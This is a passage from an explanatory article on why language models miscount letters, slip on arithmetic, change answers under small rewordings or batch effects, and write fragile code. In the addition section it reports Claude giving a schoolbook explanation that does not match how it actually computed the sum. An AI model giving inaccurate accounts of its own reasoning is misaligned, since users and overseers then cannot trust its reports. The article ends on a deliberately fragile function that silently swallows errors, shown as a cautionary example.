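Another fault had nearly the opposite effect, because it sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the top token occasionally disappeared at temperature 0. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they rewrote the code to fix the cause. This exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results,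 depending on details such as which operations had run just before. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and replaced the shortcut with an exact method.

A routing error added to the confusion by sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic's usual tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and could still finish a task after writing a bad token. Users' complaints prompted the investigation.

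### Tracing a slip to its cause

A Chinese word in an English answer could come from the model's training or from a faulty server, and it looks the same either way. Repeating the prompt doesn't show which is the cause, because an error learned in training can come and go as the model randomly samples tokens. Anthropic found that the shortcut bug was also intermittent, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

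Running the same model on a different company's servers is a better test. In late August 2025, the stray characters would have disappeared, which would have pointed to Anthropic's servers rather than the model's weights. A sudden rise in strange characters also suggests that somebody has changed the software around the model, because a released model's weights normally stay the same.

An error in Finnish inflection needs a different test, such as trying the model on other words that follow the same rule. If it gets most of them wrong, it has probably not learned the rule well. If it gets them right, the original mistake may have come from random sampling, or the model may have learned that one word badly.

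Most users can do only a little of this, because they don't control the temperature and can't see which server answered them. Even Anthropic, which has access to its own servers, took about four weeks after the first complaints to make its first fix.

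## Why do models miscount letters and slip on numbers?

The best-known small failure is miscounting the r's in "strawberry". There are three, and chatbots often said two. Models read tokens and never see the letters, which is the usual explanation for the mistake. Experiments on counting suggest this is only part of the cause, since some models appear to contain the right count and still output a wrong one.

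The strawberry question is no longer a good test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models now get it right, and presents signs that developers trained recent models on the question. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still got some small variations wrong in November 2025. Gemini, for example, failed when the word had an extra r and a parenthesis. These examples came from a few attempts to make the models fail, so they don't show how common such errors were.

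### From "strawberry" to three numbers

Most language models use a list of tokens built by an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. The online guide *Tokenization* explains that the algorithm starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. It then merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token and repeats this until the list is long enough, so common words become single tokens while rare words stay in pieces. The merges follow frequency rather than meaning, so GPT-4's tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un", "belie" and "vable".

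The same tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and replaces them with the numbers 496, 675 and 15717, as *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) shows. The model receives only those numbers, and nothing about 15717 indicates that "berry" has two r's. Other models split the word differently, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), but they also receive numbers instead of letters.

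A model can still learn about spelling indirectly. *CUTE* (2024), a test of how well models understand their own tokens, points out that models can only infer a token's letters from context during training. Text that spells words out, for instance, would help.

People often blame tokenization for much more than spelling mistakes. The tutorial *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) gives it as the reason models are bad at simple arithmetic and at languages other than English.

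### Does tokenization explain the miscounts?

Tokens don't make exact counting impossible. For "strawberry", a model could add up the r's in each token:

r's in "str" + r's in "aw" + r's in "berry" = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves that adding up the letter counts of each token gives the exact count for any plain English letter, as long as the tokens join up to give the original text. The list of tokens is finite, so a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add them. The proof doesn't show that any real model has learned to do this, and Boman reports no experiments.

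At least one commercial model does a similar sum to predict line breaks. When text has lines of a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters a line already contains to predict where it will break. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this by adding up the lengths of the tokens. Models may learn to count the characters in a line better than the r's in a word because training text contains many lines of fixed width but seldom depends on the number of r's in a word.

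In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested the token explanation. They sampled 175,000 strings of four to ten characters and asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, how often a letter occurred or where it first or last appeared. They then checked which properties of a word correlated with wrong answers.

The number of tokens in a word hardly mattered for counting. Its correlation with a correct answer averaged −0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation was −0.21 for the length of the word and −0.31 for the number of times the letter occurred. The four s's in "mississippi" are therefore harder to count than a single s, more or less regardless of how the tokenizer splits the word. Part of this pattern may come from guessing, because a model that answers "one" whenever it has no better guess will be right only about letters that occur once.

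Tokens mattered more when the models had to locate a letter. The seven models counted letters correctly 77% of the time on average, but found a letter's first position only 44% of the time and its last position 32% of the time. They did worse when the letter was inside a long token. For GPT-4o, the best of the seven, the length of that token was more strongly related to errors than any other property measured. This makes sense because a model needs to know the order of the letters inside a token to find a letter's position, but not to count how many times the letter appears.

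These results are evidence against the idea that awkward splits cause most miscounts. They can't show whether reading tokens makes counting harder in general, because all seven models read tokens rather than letters. As a cleaner test, Boman proposes giving a model the same word split into tokens in different valid ways and seeing whether its accuracy changes.

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models to count the items in 1,300 lists, each three to 15 items long. Some lists contained common English words, and others contained random strings of letters and digits, which took about four times as many tokens per item. All seven models counted the random strings more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points, which is the opposite of what we would expect if heavier tokenization caused the errors. Qwen2.5-32B, a model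 from the Chinese company Alibaba, was 70% accurate on the words and 92% accurate on the random strings.

Random strings are also more distinctive than common words, which may have made the items easier to tell apart. The result therefore doesn't rule out every explanation based on the input, but it contradicts the simple one that more tokens mean more errors.

The wrong answers followed different patterns in different models. Qwen2.5-32B often gave a nearby even number when the true count was odd. In one comparison, it correctly counted every list of 10 items but only 5% of lists of 11. Its accuracy would not drop so suddenly if it were gradually losing track of longer lists. Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were nearly always too low.

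### Counts that never reach the answer

A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. The model uses the final list to score each possible next token. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier like the one Wang and colleagues used on ungrammatical sentences, to read a particular fact from the list at a given layer. If a probe can read the correct count while the model gives a wrong one, the error arises between the count and the answer.

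Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for letter counts in open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with two to nine billion weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" with a single token. The correct answers were evenly split between one, two and three, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The models did little better. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1" whatever the word, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

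The probes did much better, recovering the correct count at the word's last token more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words that were not in their training data. They did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information had not reached that point.

Datta and colleagues then used a technique called the logit lens to convert the numbers at each layer into provisional answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer, "1", by about 30%. They conclude that late layers actively suppress the correct count. But some late shift towards the wrong answer is unsurprising, because this part of the study used about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. The evidence from the probes that the correct count is present is stronger than the evidence from the logit lens that a particular layer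 removes it.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small open models an even simpler task, counting the word "apple" in a list that repeated it ten times. Each "apple" was one token, so splitting words into tokens couldn't have caused any errors. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14. Separating the words with commas instead of spaces corrected the larger Llama model's answer but not the smaller one's.

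Venkatesh's probes read the count almost perfectly from the smaller Llama model. He traced the wrong answer to a block of calculations near the end of the network, which changed the leading candidate from 12 to 8. But 12 was also wrong, although the correct answer, 10, was among the top five candidates before that block. A simpler explanation for the probes' success is that they could have relied on the length of the prompt, since the prompts differed only in the number of repeated words.

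*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) offers a different account of how a model could contain a count without using it. For each possible next token *t*, the model has a set of output weights, w. It multiplies them by the final list of numbers, h, and adds up the results:

score(*t*) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

Suppose the model represents the count by raising h₁ and h₂ by the same amount, and the output weights for the digit "3" are 1 for h₁ and −1 for h₂. The two changes cancel out, so the score for "3" stays the same whatever the count is. The paper found that the count was stored in directions that had almost no effect on the digits' scores. Retraining only nine sets of output weights helped the models count.

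In the list experiment, Ait Hou and colleagues also trained probes. When a model's answer was wrong, the probe still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with 11% to 26% for always guessing the most common count. Correcting the output was harder. Reversing and halving the contribution of one late part of the network fixed 20% to 25% of the targeted errors in two Qwen models, but only about 5% in a Gemma model with the same kind of error. In Qwen2.5-32B, the change fixed 84 answers but broke 182 others. Two models can therefore make the same mistake for different internal reasons, and a repair that works on one may not work on another.

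All of these studies used open models, because outside researchers can't inspect the internals of most commercial ones. The models in Datta's and Venkatesh's studies were also small, with one to nine billion weights, and had to answer without written reasoning. The main models in the list study were larger, with 14 to 72 billion weights, but still well behind the leading systems of 2026. In Venkatesh's test, the smallest Qwen model miscounted the ten apples. The two larger ones counted them correctly but missed a banana hidden among nine apples. Datta and colleagues found no such improvement with size in letter counting.

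A probe is also limited as evidence, because the model may never use the information the probe finds. The probe shows only that a researcher who already has the right answers can train a classifier to find the count. Even so, the gap between what a probe can find and what the model answers appears in several kinds of task. *RepProbe* (2026) found it in models that count repeated actions in videos, which tended to answer with the same few numbers whatever the true count.

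### How a model adds without an algorithm

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model ran two calculations side by side. One estimated the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get about 92. The other used only the last digits, as in a memorised addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to get the correct answer, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

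This method can go wrong in a way that column addition usually doesn't. If the rough estimate had been 88, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which has the correct last digit but is off by exactly ten. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found that models' errors on numbers often affect individual digits like this instead of clustering around the correct value. They also found that models represent numbers digit by digit, which would help explain the pattern.

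When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, then carry the 1. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had learned to add in a different way, so a user can't rely on the model's explanation to find out how it reached its answer.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar patchwork in four older open models. One of their examples is 226 − 68 = 158. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron, a single number in a layer's calculations, became strongly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and slightly raised the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons responded to different patterns, such as an even first number. Many small increases together made 158 the highest-scoring answer, so no single neuron had to pick it out.

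The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", or a collection of rules of thumb. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's correct arithmetic. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems where it applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Other rules still supported the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero.

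They then compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, although the researchers had thought there might be fewer. But those rules gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. This helps explain why a model can solve one problem and fail at another that looks just as easy. A bag of heuristics works only when the rules for those particular numbers are strong enough, unlike column subtraction, which follows the same steps for any two numbers.

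Tokenization may affect which rules a model learns. Llama 3 8B reads every whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it never receives 226 as three digits to subtract in columns. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models reading each digit separately might work differently.

### Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?

Tokens are also a popular explanation for Karpathy's example of a model that misjudged which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. According to the review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), tokenizers often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". The model then compares the last tokens, 11 and 9, and wrongly picks 9.11 as the larger number.

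This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a sample in which Qwen2.5-7B compares 9.11 with 9.8. Its written working correctly treats the whole-number parts as equal, but then treats .11 as larger than .8 because 11 is larger than 8. The tokens might have caused this error, but so might the training text, since version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and sections of a manual are numbered the same way. A model that had learned this ordering could apply it to decimals even if it read one digit at a time.

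Researchers could separate the explanations by training two models that are identical except that one's tokenizer keeps "11" together and the other's always splits it. If both models made the mistake equally often, the tokens would not be the cause. Asking each model about software versions and then about prices would show whether it could tell the two orderings apart.

Other comparisons suggest that some errors arise later, as they do in counting. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested models on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Probes could recover the answer fairly accurately from the models' internal states, but the models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training that strengthened the internal signal also improved most models' answers. These questions mix two notations, so the result may not apply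 to comparing 9.11 with 9.9.

### Writing out the letters or running a program

A model can avoid most of these problems by writing out the letters and keeping a running count of the r's:

S, T, R (1), A, W, B, E, R (2), R (3), Y

The model no longer needs to work out which letters "berry" contains, because they are now in the text. It also never has to add more than one at a time, and its final answer is the last number it wrote. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* describes this as moving the addition outside the network. Researchers could test Boman's prediction that a correct spelling placed in the text should improve the count and a corrupted one should make it worse.

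A model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. In an example from *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), a model correctly wrote S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and then gave the number of r's as two. In a transcript from *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), a model counting all the letters in the word first guessed eight. It then misspelled the word and got nine, and reached ten only after it had numbered every letter correctly. Even then, it went back to its first guess and raised the possibility that it had the wrong word. These are single cases, but they show why the model's written working needs to include the count as well as the spelling. If the model spells the word and then guesses the total, it can still make the same mistake.

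A program is more dependable, because it works directly on characters. In Python, this line gives 3:

```
"strawberry".count("r")
```

The model still has to write the right program and copy the text into it correctly. *StringLLM* (2024) tested small open models on various text-processing tasks that they had to solve by writing programs. On random strings, three models were right 14% to 22% of the time. Further training on such tasks raised their accuracy to between 67% and 74%, with little effect on their general abilities. A single count is much easier to program than many of those tasks, and current models write far better code.

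Models don't always take these steps on their own. Some products give the model no way to run code, and some users or developers tell it to reply with only a number. Even without such limits, a model may answer immediately because the question looks easy and short questions usually get short answers in training text. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* points out that the user has to ask for Python, so the user must already suspect that the model would fail without it.

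Developers can train models to make fewer of these mistakes. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to search the web or run code. Models with a "thinking" mode already write out their working by default.

Some models now write out intermediate steps even when told not to. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had to count items and reply in a fixed format, such as only the last digit of the count. It usually wrote the full number in a sentence, then converted it to the required format. That may help it get the digit right, but software that expects a single character would reject the reply.

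## Why can a small change in a question, or no change at all, alter the answer?

A model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when the user changes a name, a number or the phrasing. It may also give two different answers to the same question. Small changes matter because models favour text that resembles their training data and learn shortcuts that work for most questions but not all. When the question stays the same, the answers differ because of the random choice of tokens and rounding errors that depend on how busy the server is.

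### Why familiar answers have an advantage

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" People in online forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers. Decoding takes no judgement because the same steps work for every message.

GPT-4's accuracy at decoding nevertheless depended on the hidden message. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested it on ordinary news sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and it decoded 51% correctly. It decoded only 13% when some of the words were replaced with unlikely ones and the order was shuffled, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The temperature was 0, so random sampling doesn't explain the gap. Poor spelling doesn't either, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words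 that it reads as single tokens.

The paper explains the gap with Bayes' rule, a formula for combining evidence with prior expectations:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Here P(input | output) measures how well a possible decoding fits the coded message, and P(output) measures how common that decoding is as a piece of text. Only one decoding fits, so how common it is shouldn't matter. But a model's estimate of the fit is imperfect. Suppose it estimates that a wrong decoding fits 1% as well as the right one. If both are equally common as text, the right one comes out 100 times more probable. If the wrong one is 1,000 times more common, it comes out 10 times more probable than the right one. One of the hidden messages contained the odd name "Annathon", which GPT-4 decoded as "Annabeth".

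McCoy and colleagues argue that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it carried out this multiplication, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter. They don't claim that the model actually multiplies these probabilities.

AI systems also do better on familiar tasks. Rot-13 is about 60 times more common in web text than rot-2, which shifts letters by two places and is no harder to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" from rot-13, but when given the same sentence in rot-2, it wrote "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it answered 457.6 rather than 490.2.

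These tests used simple prompts that didn't ask models to show their working, and the paper claims only that unfamiliar cases are harder for models, not impossible. Reasoning models are a tougher test of the idea, because their later training rewards correct answers instead of likely text. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the experiments on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. o1-preview did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable.

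o1-preview did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9% accuracy. But it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version, which a user wouldn't know from the results. When the researchers made some tasks harder, accuracy was again lower on the rare versions. For example, when all the words began with the same letter, the model was less accurate at sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order.

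Familiar answers may keep their advantage even when a model reasons in writing, because the model predicts the text of its reasoning too. A program that decodes the cipher doesn't have this problem, and many current models can write and run one, so the cipher scores are poor estimates of how a 2026 model would do on the same task. Newer evidence comes from everyday questions on which the usual answer is wrong.

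### Shortcuts in everyday questions

*Shortcut learning* is when a model learns to rely on a feature that usually goes along with the right answer but isn't what makes it right. A short distance, for example, usually means walking makes sense, but in the car-wash question, the car has to get there.

*BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, found that models did worst when the obvious answer would be right in most similar-sounding situations. They averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical requirement, such as needing the car at a car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* calls the problem salience bias, because the stated distance influences the answer more than the unstated need for a car. In one of its sample replies, the only reason given for driving is that the user might have trouble walking.

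A wrong answer alone doesn't prove that the distance caused it, so Li and colleagues put the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive". For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop. If the models based their answers on the need for a car, they should prefer "drive" for the car wash at every distance.

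Instead, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips. The car wash only lowered it by a roughly constant amount:

preference for walking to the car wash ≈ preference for walking to the coffee shop − constant

In the six models that got the original question wrong, the constant was too small to outweigh the effect of a short distance. They did not switch to driving until the car wash was between 200 metres and three kilometres away.

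The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but its answers followed the same pattern. Its preference for walking was weak to begin with. When the destination was a coffee shop 10 metres away, it gave driving a probability of about 29%, counting only the two answer words. A modest increase in that probability when the destination was a car wash was enough to produce the right answer. Someone who saw only that answer would probably think the model had noticed that the car had to be there.

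Li and colleagues also replaced either the distance or the goal in the prompt to see which affected the answer more. When the replacement contradicted the original, the distance had 8.7 to 38 times the effect of the goal. When the replacement was neutral, the ratio was 1.2 to 19. The ratio varies too much with the type of replacement to be a good measure of how much the distance matters, and Li and colleagues don't rely on it. The experiment with 14 distances is better evidence because it needs no replacement text.

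### Do the models of 2026 still take these shortcuts?

To test commercial models, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a word or two. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the right choice, because a couch is too heavy to carry. Human raters checked every scenario. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, then answered each scenario seven times in July 2026.

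The five strongest models failed to act on a hidden requirement at most 4% of the time. But when the edit removed the requirement, they still acted on it 12% to 19% of the time, compared with about 10% for the raters. Opus 4.6 was right every time a requirement applied, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually made the same choice after the requirement was removed. It seems to choose the cautious option out of habit, as a shortcut for working out whether the requirement applies.

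Models also still make the original mistake. GPT-5.4 made the right choice in only 47% of its answers to scenarios in which an object has to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models correctly chose driving 46% of the time on average. Few of them can have learned that answer from articles about the car wash.

Li and colleagues found that special prompts did little to help. They tried three kinds of instruction on four models. One kind asked the model to list the conditions that must hold before the user can reach the goal. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model gave a statistically reliable improvement, of about four percentage points. When GPT-5.4 listed the conditions, it was no better at noticing real requirements, and it applied requirements that weren't there about five percentage points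 more often. These results are a reason for caution about the success of Jo's structured prompt. Jo tested only the version of the car-wash question in which driving is right, so some of the gain could have come from a general push towards driving.

### When a model answers the sentence pattern

A model can also use a question's grammar as a shortcut to the answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) describe a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" They then replace every word except "Paris" with a random word of the same grammatical type, and the model still answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

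A likely reason is that questions about one subject often share a sentence pattern, so the pattern helps to predict the kind of answer. To test whether models can learn this link, Shaib and colleagues trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on facts from Wikipedia, using one sentence pattern for each type of fact. The largest model got 94% of the facts right in their usual pattern but only 40% in a pattern borrowed from another subject. This suggests that it relied partly on the pattern, because a model that had only memorised that Paris goes with France should have done about as well in both.

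The same model gave the original answer 93% of the time when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?" Here the sentence pattern seems to have mattered more than the meaning. When they used random words instead, the model gave the original answer only 13% of the time. The "Quickly sit" example is therefore more extreme than the model's typical behaviour.

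This experiment shows that models can learn the shortcut, but not how often they do, because the researchers designed the training data so that the shortcut would work. They also tested models already on the market. When GPT-4o judged whether a text was positive or negative, its accuracy was 69% with familiar sentence patterns and 36% with unfamiliar ones. That comparison is harder to interpret, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4o trained on the prompts in question. The researchers also counted a pattern as familiar if GPT-4o had already answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it had not, so some of the gap comes from how they sorted the patterns. They didn't test reasoning models.

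### Apple's altered school problems

The best-known claim that small changes expose a lack of reasoning comes from *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper by Apple researchers (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths questions, and wrote 50 new versions of each, changing the names and numbers but not the steps needed to solve it. In a separate test, they added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't, such as a remark that five of Oliver's kiwis were small.

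| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Most of the 25 models did worse with new names and numbers, and changing the numbers lowered performance more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models can't reason logically and instead imitate solutions from their training data. They also raised the possibility that some of the original problems had leaked into that data.

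The drop in scores when the problems were given new names and numbers turned out to be weak evidence for either idea. A model that is right 80% of the time can easily score between 72 and 88 on a set of 100 problems, so its score on the original 100 is only a rough estimate. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated that score as exact. Desi Ivanova and others objected, and Mirzadeh's team now accepts in its paper that the differences are not statistically significant under the assumptions Ivanova's group used.

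Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models with a method that does not treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent problems. Only eight models showed a significant change. They also found that the new problems tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder even if the reasoning is the same.

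They then changed the format of the worked examples before each problem in four ways. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant in any of the new formats. Larger numbers accounted for half of the remaining cases. So the results don't support a general verdict on whether language models can reason, but they do show how much can depend on a detail such as the format of the examples. With only 100 original problems, though, a modest drop could be real and still fail a significance test.

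Długosz and colleagues didn't re-examine the irrelevant clauses, however, which lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points. That drop is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of problems. In the kiwi problem, o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. Another problem gave today's prices for some school supplies and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

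School problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need, so a model that has read thousands of them may learn to use every number, as a pupil might. The mistakes are good evidence that the models took this shortcut, but they don't prove that the models couldn't reason, especially as o1-preview still solved 77% of the problems.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Li and colleagues more recently tested the effect of adding a useless detail to a scenario, such as the colour of the couch's cover. This changed the ten models' scores by at most 2.3 percentage points. A model is much less likely to use a colour by mistake than a number in a maths problem, so this doesn't show that models would now ignore the small kiwis. It does suggest that irrelevant text is not generally harmful, and that it matters whether the extra detail fits a familiar step such as subtraction.

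### When the question stays the same

A user who repeats a question word for word can get a different answer, usually because the software draws tokens at random. But answers can vary even at temperature 0 because of how computers round numbers.

Computers store most fractional and very large numbers in a format called floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions:

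```
(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0
0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1
```

On the first line, the computer would need 22 digits to store 10^20 + 0.1 exactly. Standard floating point keeps about 16, so rounding removes the 0.1, and subtracting 10^20 gives 0. On the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

Less extreme numbers have the same problem. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model adds long lists of numbers at every step, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the scores it gives to possible next tokens.

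### Why a busy server can change the answer

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that the calculations that produce a model's answer hardly ever depend on which part of the graphics chip finishes first. Many programmers had assumed that the order varies because the chip does many calculations at once and some happen to finish first, which the article says is mostly wrong. A short program in the article multiplies the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip and gets exactly the same result every time.

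The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each processing unit on the chip can add up a whole list of numbers by itself. When it is small, some units would have nothing to do, so the software may split a list between several units and then combine their subtotals. Splitting the list changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. Other people's requests affect the answer only through the size of the batch, not through their text, but a user can't see or control that size.

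These tiny rounding differences usually have no effect. If "walk" leads "drive" by 9 to 1, a change far down in the decimal places won't reverse the order. But if two tokens have scores of 20.001 and 20.000, a rounding difference of 0.002 is enough to reverse them, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the token with the highest score. The new token then becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so the rounding difference can lead to a different sentence and eventually a different answer.

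Thinking Machines Lab measured this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Most of the variety must have come later, since 992 answers still agreed at that point.

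Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are correct. The experiment counted different texts rather than errors, and many of the 80 may have differed only in style. In a program or a long calculation, one different token is more likely to affect the result.

The Claude faults of August 2025 also involved numerical precision, but they were bugs that Anthropic could fix. Answers can vary with batch size even when the software works as intended, because it is designed to add numbers in whichever order is fastest for each batch.

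### The cost of identical answers

To remove this variation, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depends on batch size. One change affects long lists of numbers that several processing units share. Ordinary software might split 1,000 numbers among four units for one batch, 250 each, and among five units for another, 200 each. The new version always cuts the list into pieces of 256, with a shorter piece at the end, however many units are free. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

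Making the answers repeatable slowed the software down. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model on one graphics chip, the ordinary software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the ordinary software. The company had made little effort to speed up the new code, so more work could reduce the delay. A provider with millions of users would still have to decide whether repeatable answers are worth any slowdown.

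Rounding differences can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, developers often use one piece of software to generate a model's attempts and another to adjust its weights. If the two round differently, they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, so the model in effect learns from the attempts of a slightly different model. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, this made the reward collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when the two calculations matched exactly, and also when the lab applied a standard correction for the mismatch.

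### Why identical answers can still depend on wording

A server that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still give a different answer to a reworded one, because the new wording consists of different tokens, which lead to different scores. Repeatable software ensures that the same prompt gets the same scores each time, but not that the right answer scores highest.

The evidence on changed questions shows this, because much of it comes from tests without sampling. McCoy and colleagues ran GPT-4 at temperature 0. Mirzadeh and colleagues always took the most probable token, except with the two o1 models, whose settings they couldn't control. Li and colleagues read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly in the test with 14 distances. With Thinking Machines Lab's software, the six failing models would have recommended walking to a nearby car wash every time.

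Removing chance can make sensitivity to wording look worse. Suppose a model prefers "drive" by 0.1 on the logarithmic scale for one wording of the car-wash question, and prefers "walk" by the same amount for another. At temperature 1, it gives the right answer about 52% of the time for the first wording and 48% for the second. At temperature 0, with no rounding differences, it is right every time for the first and wrong every time for the second. As with Model B, repeating the question would not reveal the mistake.

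Repeatable answers are still useful to developers. If a model fails on a prompt, they can reproduce the failure exactly, change one word, and know that any difference in the answer comes from that word. They have to make such changes to find out whether a model is brittle.

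## Why is AI-written code fragile?

Fragile code works when the model delivers it but breaks later under unusual input, heavy load, or changes elsewhere in the program. Unlike a wrong answer in a chat, which does its damage once, a bug can do damage every time the program runs, long after the model wrote it. A model may write a particular bug by chance, but once a developer saves the code, the same conditions will usually trigger the same failure.

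There is good evidence that AI-written code contains many such bugs. It is much less clear whether it contains more of them than human-written code, because several of the largest studies have no human comparison and the others have conflicting results.

### A function that hides its own failures

Suppose that a shop's till saves each day's sales in a file, with one amount per line. The owner asks a model for a function that adds up the amounts and returns zero for a day without sales, and gets this:

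```
def total_sales(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return sum(float(line) for line in f)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

When something goes wrong, Python raises an exception, which normally stops the program with an error message. Here, the last two lines catch almost any exception and return 0 instead.

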